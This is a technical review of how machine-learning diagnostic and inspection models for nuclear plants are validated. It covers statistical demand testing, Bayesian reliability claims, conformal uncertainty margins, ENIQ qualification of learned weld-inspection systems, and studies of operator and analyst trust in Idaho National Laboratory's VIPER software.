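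Najar and Wang compared two designs. In the first, the classification feeds into the temperature prediction, and in the second, the network produces both outputs at once. The first classified 96.96% of the test samples correctly and the second 93.90%. They chose the second because it is simpler and faster, and explained that one. Its most common reported error was classifying a medium break as large, which happened 206 times. They report a root mean squared error of 19.78 for the second design on the test data, which implies a mean squared error of about 391, but they list 961.28, probably a misprint for 391.28.

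Much of the high accuracy may come from how Najar and Wang divided the data. They split 44,639 samples into 70% for training, 20% for testing and 10% for tuning, and do not mention keeping all samples from a simulated accident in the same set. If samples from one accident ended up in both the training and test sets, the network only had to recognise situations almost identical to ones it had learned. The first design's training and test accuracies differ by just 0.02 percentage points, which would fit this explanation. Holding out entire break sizes would be a harder and more useful test, and data from a second simulator would show whether the accuracy depends on features specific to PCTRAN.

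SHAP ranked steam generator pressure first for both outputs. Najar and Wang consider this reasonable because losing coolant reduces the heat that the steam generators can remove. The ranking may be correct, but the simulation does not test it. A disturbance in the Tennessee Eastman process usually enters at one place, so engineers can at least list the variables nearby. But a large pipe break disturbs almost every reading in a reactor, and knowing the size of the break does not show which readings the network used. Najar and Wang could check this by varying the steam generator pressure alone and seeing whether the classification changes. Their conclusion that the explanations establish operators' trust has even less support, since no operators took part.

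### Silencing parts of a reactor language model

Developers have begun adding language models to these diagnostic tools. Idaho National Laboratory's *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* describes adding them to VIPER, its maintenance software. The inputs to a language model are harder to list than five sensor readings, so some researchers study the model's internal workings instead.

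Lee (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, adapted a small version of Google's Gemma to answer questions about boiling water reactors. Another language model, GPT-4o, wrote 1,304 questions and answers from technical documents. Lee used 80% of them for training and the rest for evaluation. The training method, LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additional sets of weights.

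Lee then compared the average activity of each unit in one late layer before and after training and picked the six that had changed most. To test whether these units mattered, he set their outputs to zero and asked the evaluation questions again. This is a more direct test than an attribution because it involves changing the model's workings and observing the result.

He scored the answers with BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words an answer shares with a reference answer.

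| Model | Average BLEU score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.027 |
| Adapted | 0.150 |
| Adapted, with all six units silenced | 0.139 |

Silencing all six units lowered the score significantly, but only by 0.011, about 9% of the 0.123 gained through training. Most of what the model learned must therefore be elsewhere. Silencing one of the six on its own raised the score slightly, to 0.152. Lee does not report silencing six other units from the same layer as a control, so the experiment cannot show that these six are special. He also chose the units using the same questions he tested them on.

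BLEU is a weak measure for a reactor adviser. Changing "open the valve" to "close the valve" in a long answer would barely affect the score, and Lee acknowledges that BLEU does not measure factual accuracy. Some of the gain from training may reflect style, since the average answer shrank from 71.4 words to 22.9, perhaps closer to the length of the short reference answers.

Lee also assigns roles to individual units. He calls one a "procedural logic neuron" because, with that unit silenced, the model gave a nonsensical answer about when to switch from emergency procedures to severe accident guidelines. Silencing that unit alone had no statistically significant effect on the overall score, so the name is based on a handful of answers. Lee suggests that plants could eventually monitor such units while the model is running and treat unusual activity as a warning. Before anyone relied on that,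 an experimenter would need to write new questions about procedures, have reactor specialists mark the answers for correctness, and show that silencing this unit lowers the marks more than silencing others does.

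## Statistical testing and blind trials

A safety function's probability of failure on demand is the chance that it fails when needed. Testers can put an upper limit on this probability by presenting the function with many demands and counting the failures. They don't need to understand how the function works, which makes the approach attractive for learned models. However, supporting a strong claim requires a very large number of demands, and plant records usually contain far fewer than their length suggests.

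### How many demands a claim needs

Suppose a function fails on a fraction p of demands and the demands are independent. It handles one demand correctly with probability 1 − p, and n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim that p is below 0.001, a tester chooses n so that a function with p = 0.001 would have at most a 5% chance of getting through without a failure:

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2

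The tester therefore needs 2,995 demands without a failure. The same calculation gives the other entries in the table.

| Claim about p | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

A rate of one in a million, the figure Bye gave for nuclear process control, would take about 3 million demands.

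*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that 95% confidence, in the classical sense, means that a function worse than the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It does not mean that the function has a 95% chance of being better than the limit, because that probability also depends on what the assessor believed before the test.

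A function that only just meets the claim will usually fail the trial. If its true failure probability is 1 in 2,000, it completes 2,995 demands without failure only 22% of the time, and even at 1 in 10,000 it fails about one trial in four. The tester can allow one failure by planning for 4,742 demands, but has to decide this in advance, because stopping at 2,995 if there are no failures and continuing to 4,742 if there is one accepts bad functions more than 5% of the time. Poor functions usually fail early. For example, a model that is right 97% of the time has only a 5% chance of completing its first 100 demands without failure.

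The test demands also have to resemble the real ones, both in kind and in how often each kind occurs. A protection function that has handled 2,995 large pipe breaks may still miss small ones. Testers also have to know the right response to every demand, or they will miss failures. Simulators help because the experimenter chooses the accident. If each simulated accident took ten minutes, one simulator would need 21 days for 2,995 demands and 208 days for 29,956.

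### The limits of testing

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered software that runs continuously and has not failed during a test of length t₀. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, they derived the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If an observer with no prior opinion of the software sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure, they should give it a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, a 9% chance of running another 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of running another million. Civil aircraft rules required fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The same observer would need to see a billion hours without failure before giving the software a 50% chance of running another billion.

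In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion by calculating how long testing would take. For a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight, the mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

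Systems that act rarely are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculated the test time for the same requirement, assuming that each test takes a tenth of a second. Testing would take 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, 32 years for one that receives an input every hour, and 16 days for one that receives an input every month. They warn that these figures are optimistic, because slower systems usually take longer to run and someone has to check each answer. Still, a shutdown function that acts once or twice a year is much closer to the 16-day end of that range.

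In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny having set the fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 that readers often attribute to them. They say the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can feasibly collect. Cheap computing has made much longer simulated tests possible. With these tests, the main doubt is whether the test equipment works and detects wrong answers. If developers also trained a learned model on the simulator that supplies the test, an error in the simulator's physics would affect both the model and the test, and no test result would reveal it.

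Some engineers reject probabilities for design faults because they consider such figures impossible to demonstrate and likely to encourage self-deception. Others accept that nobody can demonstrate a one-in-a-billion failure rate, and conclude that following good development practice should be enough. Littlewood and Strigini reply to both groups that a calculation showing limited grounds for confidence is still useful, because a regulator can see from it how much risk remains. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the process industry's main standard, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its top safety integrity level but also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

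Nuclear plants have avoided part of the problem by dividing the claim between systems. At Sizewell B in England, the target probability of failure was 1 in 1,000 for the software-based primary protection system and 1 in 10,000 for a hardwired secondary one. Littlewood and Strigini give the product, 1 in 10 million, as the figure for the plant's protection as a whole. Multiplying is only correct if the two systems fail independently. They point out that separately developed programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so two programs are more likely to fail together than the product of their failure probabilities would indicate. A hardwired system probably shares fewer weaknesses with a program than a second program would, but both may still be built to the same mistaken requirement.

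### Counting earlier evidence

Bayesian methods start from what an assessor already has reason to believe and update it with the test results. They can reduce the number of tests needed, but they also let an assessor reach almost any conclusion by starting from a convenient belief. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a more cautious version, in which the assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports and the calculation finds the least favourable result consistent with them.

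Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, set out a simple case. Before testing, the assessor has confidence θ that the failure probability is no greater than an engineering goal ε, and wants to show that it is no greater than a looser requirement b. In the worst case, all the favourable belief sits exactly at ε and all the rest just above b. After n demands without a failure, the confidence that the requirement holds is then:

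θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

With a goal of 1 in 10,000 and a requirement of 1 in 1,000, the formula gives these numbers:

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence in the requirement |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 70% | 2,329 |
| 50% | 3,270 |

An assessor who was 95% confident at the start would need no tests. The reduction in testing therefore comes entirely from the earlier evidence, which must justify the starting figure. For conventional software, that evidence might be a proof or a long record in similar plants. A new learned model usually has neither, and its accuracy on held-out data is rarely good enough to make 1 in 10,000 believable.

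Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derived the worst-case chance that a system will handle a given number of future demands without failure. If an assessor is 90% confident that the probability of failure per demand is at most the goal of 1 in 10,000, and has no other opinion, the worst-case chance of handling the next 1,000 demands is 81% before any test. After 3,000 successes, their formula gives 89.5%. More successes could never raise it above 90.5%, because the assessor's stated beliefs don't rule out a failure probability of exactly 1 in 10,000.

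### Why hourly readings are not separate demands

A diagnostic model faces a demand only when there is a fault to find. If debris fouls the waterbox four times in a year, a year of hourly readings from one pump has 8,760 rows but only four demands. Detecting all four supports, at 95% confidence, only the claim that the model misses fewer than 53% of episodes, whereas 8,760 independent demands without a miss would be enough to support a claim of 1 in 1,000. The rows don't count as independent demands because readings within an episode are nearly identical, so a model that recognises fouling at noon will almost certainly recognise it at one o'clock, and one that misses it will probably go on missing it.

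Salako and Zhao model this with two numbers, the failure probability x and the probability λ that one failure follows another. The chance of n successes in a row is:

(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals x, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is 0.99, errors come in runs averaging 100 hours, or about four days. Showing that x is below 1 in 1,000 then takes about 299,000 hourly readings, or 34 years of data from one pump. At λ = 1, a system with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of passing a test of any length, so making the test longer provides no more evidence.

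An assessor seldom knows λ. Salako and Zhao therefore studied one who thinks the tests are probably independent but sees a 5% chance that they are positively correlated. As successes accumulate, the assessor's worst-case confidence rises at first but then falls towards zero, because an extremely long perfect record looks more like the result of easy tests or a faulty checker than of a reliable system. Their companion work found cases where a record with some failures supports more confidence than a perfect one. This is probably because isolated failures show that the tests can catch errors and that errors don't come in long runs.

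The Salem pumps share a river, so as pumps from that plant are added, the number of independent demands grows more slowly than the number of pumps. Adding pumps from plants on different rivers would increase it more. An assessor could roughly count the independent demands by treating each fouling episode at the site as one demand, however many pumps it affected.

### After retraining

Test counts apply only to the version of the program that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, which could make the software worse by any amount. Gaining confidence in the repaired version requires running it for a long time without failure. Even when every repair works, reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. After 40 failures in one command and control system they examined, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time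 to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times.

Retraining a learned model is a more drastic change than most repairs. A programmer who corrects one rule can show which other rules are unaffected, but retraining can change every parameter in the model. The old version's successes are then weak evidence about the new version, unless the developers can show that the new version is no worse. Salako and Zhao describe Bayesian methods for using this kind of argument, and the verifiers that compare two networks could supply part of the evidence.

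The new version can repeat the test overnight on a library of recorded or simulated demands. The developers must never use that library for training or for choosing between versions. If they try five unacceptable versions, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 23% chance that at least one will pass. A plant that expects to retrain its model each year should therefore plan for new test demands each year.

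### Uncertainty estimates for single predictions

A failure probability describes a model's performance over many demands, but an engineer looking at a single prediction wants to know how far to rely on it. Several methods give each output a margin of error, and Wu and colleagues compare the main ones for nuclear engineering.

A deep ensemble is a group of networks with the same design, trained separately from different random starting points. Each network predicts a value and a variance, which measures the expected scatter around that value. The total variance is the average of the networks' own variances plus the variance of their predictions. If three networks predict bearing temperatures of 139, 140 and 141 °F, each with a variance of 1, the combined standard deviation is 1.3 °F. If they predict 130, 140 and 150 °F, it rises to 8.2 °F. Disagreement between the predictions is a useful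 warning, but an ensemble does not guarantee that its margins are wide enough. Because the networks learned from the same data, their predictions can be close together and all wrong in the same way.

Bayesian neural networks replace each fitted number with a probability distribution, so every prediction is a distribution too. The resulting error margins are right if the starting assumptions are, but nobody can do the exact calculation for a network of useful size, so developers use approximations that weaken the guarantee. Monte Carlo dropout is simpler. It runs one network many times with random neurons switched off and measures how much the predictions vary. Gaussian processes, which predict from nearby data points, allow an exact calculation, but the result depends on an assumed rule for how similar neighbouring points should be.

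Conformal prediction gives a guarantee without assumptions about the model. The simplest version works as follows:

1. Train the model, then run it on 99 readings that it has not seen.
2. Record the size of each error and rank the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 95th error in the ranking, say 1.8 °F.
4. Give every new prediction a margin of 1.8 °F either way.

When 99 errors are ranked by size, a new error is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 gaps they create, including the one at each end. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest. The proof requires the old and new readings to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Consecutive hourly readings are not exchangeable, since 99 of them cover only four days of similar weather.

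The 95% is also an average over all readings. If 80% of readings come from steady operation and the margin always covers them, it could cover just 75% of readings from disturbances, when staff most need it, and still average 95%. Higher reliability also requires more held-out readings, with at least 999 needed for a finite 99.9% margin.

Wu and colleagues tested these methods on 1,000 artificial data points whose true scatter was largest in the middle of the range. Simple conformal prediction gave a constant margin, which was too wide at the edges and too narrow in the middle. Monte Carlo dropout and the Gaussian process also gave nearly constant margins. The deep ensemble came close to the true scatter, and so did a conformal method that uses a second model to predict the size of the errors. The conformal method worked well when the second model was XGBoost but much worse when it was a neural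 network. Anyone comparing methods for a plant should therefore check the margins separately in each operating condition, because margins that cover the right percentage of points overall can still cover too few in some conditions.

Reactor data allow a more demanding check. *Uncertainty Quantification of Machine Learning to Establish AI Trustworthiness* (Wu, 2023), presented at an NRC workshop, describes neural networks that predict how neutron activity varies along the fuel in South Africa's SAFARI-1 research reactor. It compares the networks' uncertainty margins with measurements from fuel assemblies and operating cycles left out of training.

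If plant conditions shift and readings move outside the range of the training data, a Gaussian process widens its margins and the models in an ensemble often start to disagree. A plant can also check directly how much training data lie near a new reading. *Evaluating the reliability of machine-learning-based predictions…* (2024), which deals with plant instrumentation, cites several methods for estimating how densely data cover a region. None of these methods can detect a change in what the readings mean if the readings themselves still resemble the training data. For example, when a pump's impeller wears, the same current and temperatures may correspond to a different flow. A conformal margin computed before the wear may then cover far fewer than 95% of the true values. Only new measurements would reveal this, as with a proof that relies on outdated equations.

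### Probability of detection in weld inspection

Nuclear plants already use blind trials to qualify the people and equipment that inspect welds for cracks, a job that learned models are starting to share. Inspectors send ultrasound into the metal and study the echoes. This is a form of non-destructive testing because it leaves the component intact. In a blind trial, inspectors examine test pieces with deliberate flaws, without knowing how many there are or where.

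Large cracks are easier to find than small ones, so engineers describe performance with a probability-of-detection curve. They record each flaw in the trial as a hit or a miss and fit a curve against flaw size a, often of this form:

ln[POD / (1 − POD)] = β₀ + β₁ ln a

For example, with β₀ = −4, β₁ = 4 and a in millimetres, the curve gives:

| Flaw size | 1 mm | 2 mm | 3 mm | 5 mm | 8 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
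| Probability of detection | 2% | 23% | 60% | 92% | 99% |

The fitted curve reaches 90% at 4.7 mm. Because a trial has a limited number of flaws, the true curve may lie lower, so engineers draw a 95% confidence limit below the fitted curve. The flaw size they can rely on is the one at which this limit reaches 90%, which is larger than 4.7 mm.

A simpler trial uses flaws of a single size. An inspector with a true detection probability of 90% would find all of 28 flaws with probability 0.9²⁸ = 5.2%, and all of 29 with probability 0.9²⁹ = 4.7%. Finding all 29 therefore supports a claim of at least 90% detection at 95% confidence. This is the first row of the earlier table, with a missed flaw counted as a failure. The trial is hard to pass, since an inspector who finds 95% of such flaws has only a 23% chance of finding all 29. If one miss is allowed, the same claim requires 46 flaws.

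If the flaws vary in size, 29 hits support only a claim about average performance on that mix, and good results on the large, easy flaws can hide poor results on the small ones. A count of hits, like recall at Salem, ignores false alarms, so the trial also needs many sound sections of weld, and the supplier has to fix the alarm threshold before the trial.

Learned models create a new way to overcount trials. A fixed model gives the same output each time it is given the same file, so running it 29 times on one crack recording counts as one trial. Developers short of cracked specimens also insert recorded crack signals into scans of defect-free welds. If 29 test images contain variations of three real cracks, detecting the crack in every image is closer to three hits in three trials, which supports a detection rate of only 37% or more at 95% confidence.

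### How European practice treats learned models

The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) publishes the method that many European nuclear plants follow. In the latest edition, *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), ENIQ accepts that a trial with enough flaws to prove detection statistically is often impractical. The method combines practical trials with a technical justification, a written case that draws on physics, modelling, laboratory work and experience. The justification must show that an inspection that found the flaws in the test pieces would also find the other flaws that could occur. An independent body assesses the evidence, and the qualification holds only within stated limits on the component, flaws and equipment. For a learned model, those limits would form part of the operating domain.

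Gandossi and Simola (2007), in *A Bayesian Framework for the Quantitative Modelling of the ENIQ Methodology*, note that the methodology usually produces a statement on whether there is high confidence in the inspection. A plant's risk analysts would need to convert that statement into a probability, which is the purpose of the framework.

ENIQ addressed learned models in Recommended Practice 13, ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021). It separates four uses:

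| Use of the model | What the human analyst examines | What needs qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Independent second check | All the data | The model, if its results could influence the analyst |
| Alerts during analysis | All the data | The model, because it influences the analyst |
| Screening | Only the areas the model marks | Detection and location, plus any sizing or classification by the model |
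| Fully automatic analysis | Nothing | Every part of the analysis |

ENIQ concludes that the model needs qualification in all four uses, since even a supposedly independent check may affect the analyst. The way the model and analyst are combined can greatly change how many flaws they find. Suppose each finds 90% of flaws, independently of the other. With screening, a flaw is found only if both detect it, so they find 81%. With an independent second check, either can detect it, so they find 99%. But cracks that return weak echoes are hard for both to detect, just as difficult inputs are hard for separately written programs. If the model and analyst missed exactly the same flaws, both arrangements would find 90%. Only a trial of the analyst and model together can show where the actual detection rate falls between these figures.

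The practice requires suppliers to stop all learning before qualification. A second copy may continue to learn from new inspection data, but nobody may use its results until it has been qualified as a new version. Suppliers must keep the final test data separate from the data used for training and for monitoring it. ENIQ calls the monitoring data the "test" set, which machine-learning developers usually call the "validation" set.

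Conventional qualification uses open trials, in which the flaws are known, to check the procedure, and blind trials to check the people. For a learned model, ENIQ recommends a single blind trial for both purposes. It should include flaws smaller than the required size, to show how much margin there is, and flaws that are difficult for physical reasons. Flaw types that were rare in the training data may also belong in it, because the model can miss a crack that any inspector would recognise.

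One possible pass mark in the practice is detection of every flaw at or above the required size. In a small trial this is weak evidence, since ten detections out of ten show only that the detection rate is at least 74%, at 95% confidence. In a conventional qualification, the technical justification provides further evidence through physical reasoning. If a 5 mm crack at the worst angle returns a clear echo, physics implies that a larger crack at a better angle will too. There is no equivalent argument that a network which recognises the first echo will recognise the second. ENIQ expects the case for a learned model to rest more on experiments than on physical reasoning, and says that it may need more evidence and additional flaws. This seems right, and it removes much of the reason for accepting small trials.

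ENIQ considers false alarms an early sign of trouble because an inspection offers many more chances to raise a false alarm than to miss a flaw. If a model examines 10,000 sections of sound weld and its false alarm rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, staff will see about 50 alarms instead of 10. A similar rise in missed cracks could stay hidden for years. The sign is not dependable, though, because a badly coupled ultrasonic probe weakens every echo, which could reduce both false alarms and detections.

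### The case for learned inspection models so far

ENIQ sees consistency as the main advantage of learned models. Even experienced inspectors vary from day to day and may perform differently in a trial than in a cramped space at the plant. A fixed model should perform in service as it did in qualification, provided its input data are similar.

Finland has been among the more active countries. *Machine learning for NDT in the Finnish nuclear industry* reports that recent models, some developed by its own authors, have shown "super-human performance" in detecting flaws. It attributes this to data augmentation, which generates a large training set from a small number of flawed specimens. The qualification bodies consulted for the paper considered the ENIQ framework flexible enough for such systems. Outperforming inspectors on a shared set of test images would not by itself establish a probability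 of detection in the plant. The strength of the evidence also depends on how many separate cracks the images contained and whether the training set included variations of the same ones.

Other industries take a similar approach. Lindgren's *Validated and Deployable AI/ML for NDT Data Diagnostics* describes US Air Force projects that combine learned models with rules and physical models to assist inspectors. Lindgren argues that engineering decisions require statistical bounds on performance. For ships and offshore structures, Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Note for the Use of Machine Learning and AI in NDE* leaves responsibility for the result with qualified people and organisations.

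The April 2026 edition of the ENIQ methodology added Recommended Practice 13 to its supporting documents, so learned models now have a recognised place in the European approach. The methodology is guidance, not a code or standard, and the parties to each inspection decide whether it needs qualification at all. Recommended Practice 13 allows practical trials to be omitted where a model has already worked in a similar setting and the supplier can show that its data have not changed. For a new weld geometry or a different ultrasonic probe, the supplier would find that hard to show without testing the model on known flaws again.

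## Experiments with operators and maintenance analysts

In a blind weld trial, experimenters count the flaws that an inspector and a model together find. They can test a model's advice and explanations in the same way, by giving people cases with known answers and counting their correct decisions. The Idaho studies of nuclear maintenance staff have mostly recorded opinions rather than decisions, but people's opinion of a model can improve while their decisions get worse.

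### What an experiment has to measure

To show that explanations help, an experiment needs one group that sees only the model's output and another that sees the same output with an explanation. A third group that sees only the plant readings would show whether the model itself helps. The experimenters have to know the true answer in every case, and the model has to be wrong in some of them.

The share of correct decisions, the obvious result to report, can hide a problem. In the invented results below, analysts see the model's diagnosis for each of 100 pump readings and then judge the reading as fouled or healthy. The model is right for 80 readings and wrong for 20.

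| | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed | Correct decisions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 64 of 80 (80%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 76 | 1.09 |
| Explanation A | 76 of 80 (95%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 82 | 1.12 |
| Explanation B | 72 of 80 (90%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 88 | 2.12 |

Explanation A raises the number of correct decisions from 76 to 82, an improvement a supplier could truthfully advertise, but analysts who see it also follow far more of the wrong diagnoses. They have mainly become more willing to accept any diagnosis from the model, and an analyst who accepted every diagnosis would have made 80 correct decisions. With explanation B, analysts follow more of the right diagnoses and fewer of the wrong ones, as calibrated trust requires.

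The last column comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to measure how well people tell a faint signal from noise. Here the task is to tell right advice from wrong advice:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of right diagnoses that people follow, and F is the share of wrong diagnoses that they follow. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero means that people follow right and wrong diagnoses equally often. Explanation A leaves d′ almost unchanged, while explanation B nearly doubles it. A second measure, c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2, is lower when people are more willing to follow diagnoses, whether right or wrong. It drops from −0.29 to −1.08 with explanation A but rises slightly to −0.22 with explanation B.

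*Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information* (2025) proposes this approach for language models in nuclear plants.

The difference between A and B becomes serious if the model gets worse. Suppose plant conditions change and the model is right only half the time, while the analysts still follow right and wrong advice at the same rates as before. Out of 100 readings, they would judge 70 correctly without an explanation, 85 with explanation B and between 62 and 63 with explanation A. Explanation A improves decisions only while the model is right more than two thirds of the time.

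Experimenters should also count false alarms and missed faults separately, because following them has different consequences.

Wrong diagnoses are the hardest cases to collect in sufficient numbers. With 20 in each condition, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 8 versus 4 more than one time in five. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs about 80 wrong diagnoses per condition, or 400 cases with this model. It needs more if a few people make all the decisions, because one person's decisions resemble each other. Experimenters can add wrong diagnoses, but participants who notice that the model often fails will probably rely on it less than they would at work.

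A questionnaire about trust is much cheaper but doesn't measure any of this. Agarwal and colleagues cite research by Merritt in which people's perceptions of a machine explained over half of the variation in their trust, beyond what its actual characteristics explained, so trust can change even when the machine doesn't. They also cite evidence that people who lose confidence in their own manual performance may use automation more without trusting it more.

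*Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), a literature review on AI in nuclear plants, lists operator skill and perceived risk among the factors related to trust. Results from students with nothing at stake may therefore not carry over to a control room.

### Two analysts and six scenarios

In 2022, Agarwal and colleagues showed the output of a Salem fouling model to two analysts. Each saw six scenarios for a single pump. The model diagnosed fouling in three scenarios and a healthy pump in the other three, with low (50–70%), medium (71–90%) or high (above 90%) confidence.

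The screen showed the diagnosis, the confidence level, the pump's readings, a ranking of the inputs by importance and the power the plant was losing. The team left out most other data so that decisions would depend on the model rather than on the analysts' own diagnostic skill. The analysts thought aloud while an experimenter worked the mouse. For each scenario, the analysts had to either recommend maintenance or delay it until they had more information.

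The team had expected a particular decision in four of the six scenarios.

| Model's diagnosis | Confidence | Analyst A | Analyst B | Expected decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Low | Delay | Delay | None stated |
| Healthy | Medium | Delay | Delay | Delay |
| Healthy | High | Delay | Delay | Delay |
| Fouled | Low | Delay | Delay | None stated |
| Fouled | Medium | Delay | Delay | Maintenance |
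| Fouled | High | Delay | Maintenance | Maintenance |

Analyst A matched the expectation in two of the four cases and analyst B in three. The accompanying text counts three departures from the expectation for A and two for B, but the table shows only two and one. The analysts chose maintenance in only one of twelve decisions. Someone who always answered "delay" without looking at the screen would have matched two of the four expectations, as many as analyst A did.

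The results cannot be used to calculate d′ because the expected decisions were the team's predictions, not known correct answers. The study also had no condition without the explanation, so it could not show the explanation's effect. When the model reported a healthy pump, a decision to delay could equally have come from trust in the model or from ordinary caution.

The analysts' comments were more informative than their decisions. Neither analyst thought the temperatures of the motor's winding and its two bearings were much use in diagnosing fouling. When the explanation ranked these inputs highly, both became more sceptical and wanted to investigate further. They were surprised that the model used the bearing temperatures at all, and recommended removing them from the main parameters on display.

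Their scepticism may well have been justified, since the Salem models had probably used the outboard bearing temperature as an indicator of the season. In that case, a faithful explanation lowered the analysts' trust for a good reason, yet it would count as a failure in a study that scored explanations by how much they increased trust. Removing the temperatures from the screen while the model still used them would probably make the model more popular, but would also hide the problem the analysts had noticed.

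Both analysts said they would trust the model more if it made decisions the way they did, and both asked for trends over time. One said that showing the history of the motor current on the same display would increase trust. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the analysts were confusing trust with being able to check the model quickly. Staff at nuclear plants normally check a reading against other sources, even when they are confident in it. An experiment that prevents these checks tests the model under conditions that a plant would be unwise to allow.

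Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they failed to measure trust. They had planned to use two indicators: whether an analyst agreed with the model and whether the analyst made the expected decision. But the model gave only a diagnosis, so the analysts had no recommendation to agree with. They also received no realistic feedback on whether their decisions were right. Even when a decision matched the expectation, the analyst might have relied on personal judgement alone. Yet in the same report, Agarwal and colleagues describe the results as showing "conclusively" that the participants had no significant trust in the model unless it matched their own view. That conclusion is too strong for a study of twelve decisions by two people.

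### The 2023 survey

Walker and colleagues showed a simplified version of the software at a 2023 conference on nuclear instrumentation and control and received 32 survey responses. Eleven respondents described themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning, and only two had no experience with it.

| Statement | Disagree or strongly disagree | Neutral | Agree or strongly agree |
|---|---|---|---|
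| The display gave enough information to trust the recommendation | 0 | 5 | 27 |
| The explanation chart made me comfortable with the recommendation | 0 | 4 | 28 |
| I would be comfortable deciding without fully understanding the algorithm | 9 | 12 | 11 |
| I would trust the model over my own contrary conclusion | 9 | 16 | 7 |

Walker and colleagues interpret the results as supporting the hypothesis that the software's explanations foster trust. But all the respondents saw the explanation chart, so the study cannot show how many would have been just as comfortable without it. The last row is the closest to a measure of reliance, and only 7 of the 32 said they would follow the model against their own judgement. We cannot tell whether 7 is too many or too few without knowing whether the model or the respondent would be right.

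The survey also found correlations of about 0.6 between some of the answers. People who thought the display gave enough information tended to be more comfortable making decisions without understanding the algorithm. Walker and colleagues consider this common sense, but it could also mean that some respondents tend to agree with any statement in a survey. The researchers acknowledge that the sample was small and probably did not include any of the maintenance analysts for whom they designed the software.

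They also proposed an experiment with 12 maintenance scenarios, some with the model's recommendation and some without. It would record speed and accuracy, but its main measure would be how confident participants felt. If the recommendation made participants more confident, Walker and colleagues would conclude that the model had improved the participants' decision-making. That doesn't follow, because a wrong recommendation can also make people more confident. Only the recommendation would differ between the two versions of the screen, so the experiment would not test the explanation. With accuracy as the main measure and some deliberately wrong recommendations, the same 12 scenarios would make a useful pilot study.

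### The 2024 demonstration

By 2024, Idaho National Laboratory had improved its VIPER software with trends, historical comparisons and a language model that answers questions about the display. Researchers first demonstrated it at a utility's innovation event. Each demonstration lasted two to five minutes, and 14 to 24 employees answered each of four questions.

The employees' response was largely positive. When the researchers asked what was missing from the display, the most common answer was "nothing", and 17 of 22 comments on unnecessary content said there was none. Other employees wanted normal limits beside the current readings or an estimate of the time to failure. Three remarks expressed a fear that AI would replace people, which could lower trust in even a perfect model. The employees had only watched the software and had not used it to make decisions.

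Seven people with some maintenance experience then took part in a usability study lasting 30 to 60 minutes. They explored the display for ten minutes without instructions, giving spoken commands to a researcher who operated it. After an explanation and a fouling scenario, they answered questions about the design. Six of the seven correctly identified the model's current diagnosis.

They also filled in standard questionnaires:

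| Measure | Scale | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of use | 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult) | 2.71 |
| Mental demand | 1 to 20 | 7.00 |
| Frustration | 1 to 20 | 6.29 |
| Information available | 1 to 20 | 16.00 |
| Attention required | 1 to 20 | 12.71 |

These scores suggest that the display was fairly easy to use, although seven people are too few for precise averages. The last two rows come from a questionnaire on situational awareness, or a person's grasp of what is going on. Such ratings can be misleading because someone who has overlooked a fault does not know they have missed anything.

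Most participants said they relied on the feature-importance table to verify the model's diagnosis. Idaho National Laboratory takes this as a sign that they used the table as intended. However, the table describes the same model that made the diagnosis, so it cannot independently confirm that the diagnosis is right. An analyst has to go beyond the table to verify anything, for example by checking the trend in temperature rise when the table ranks that feature first.

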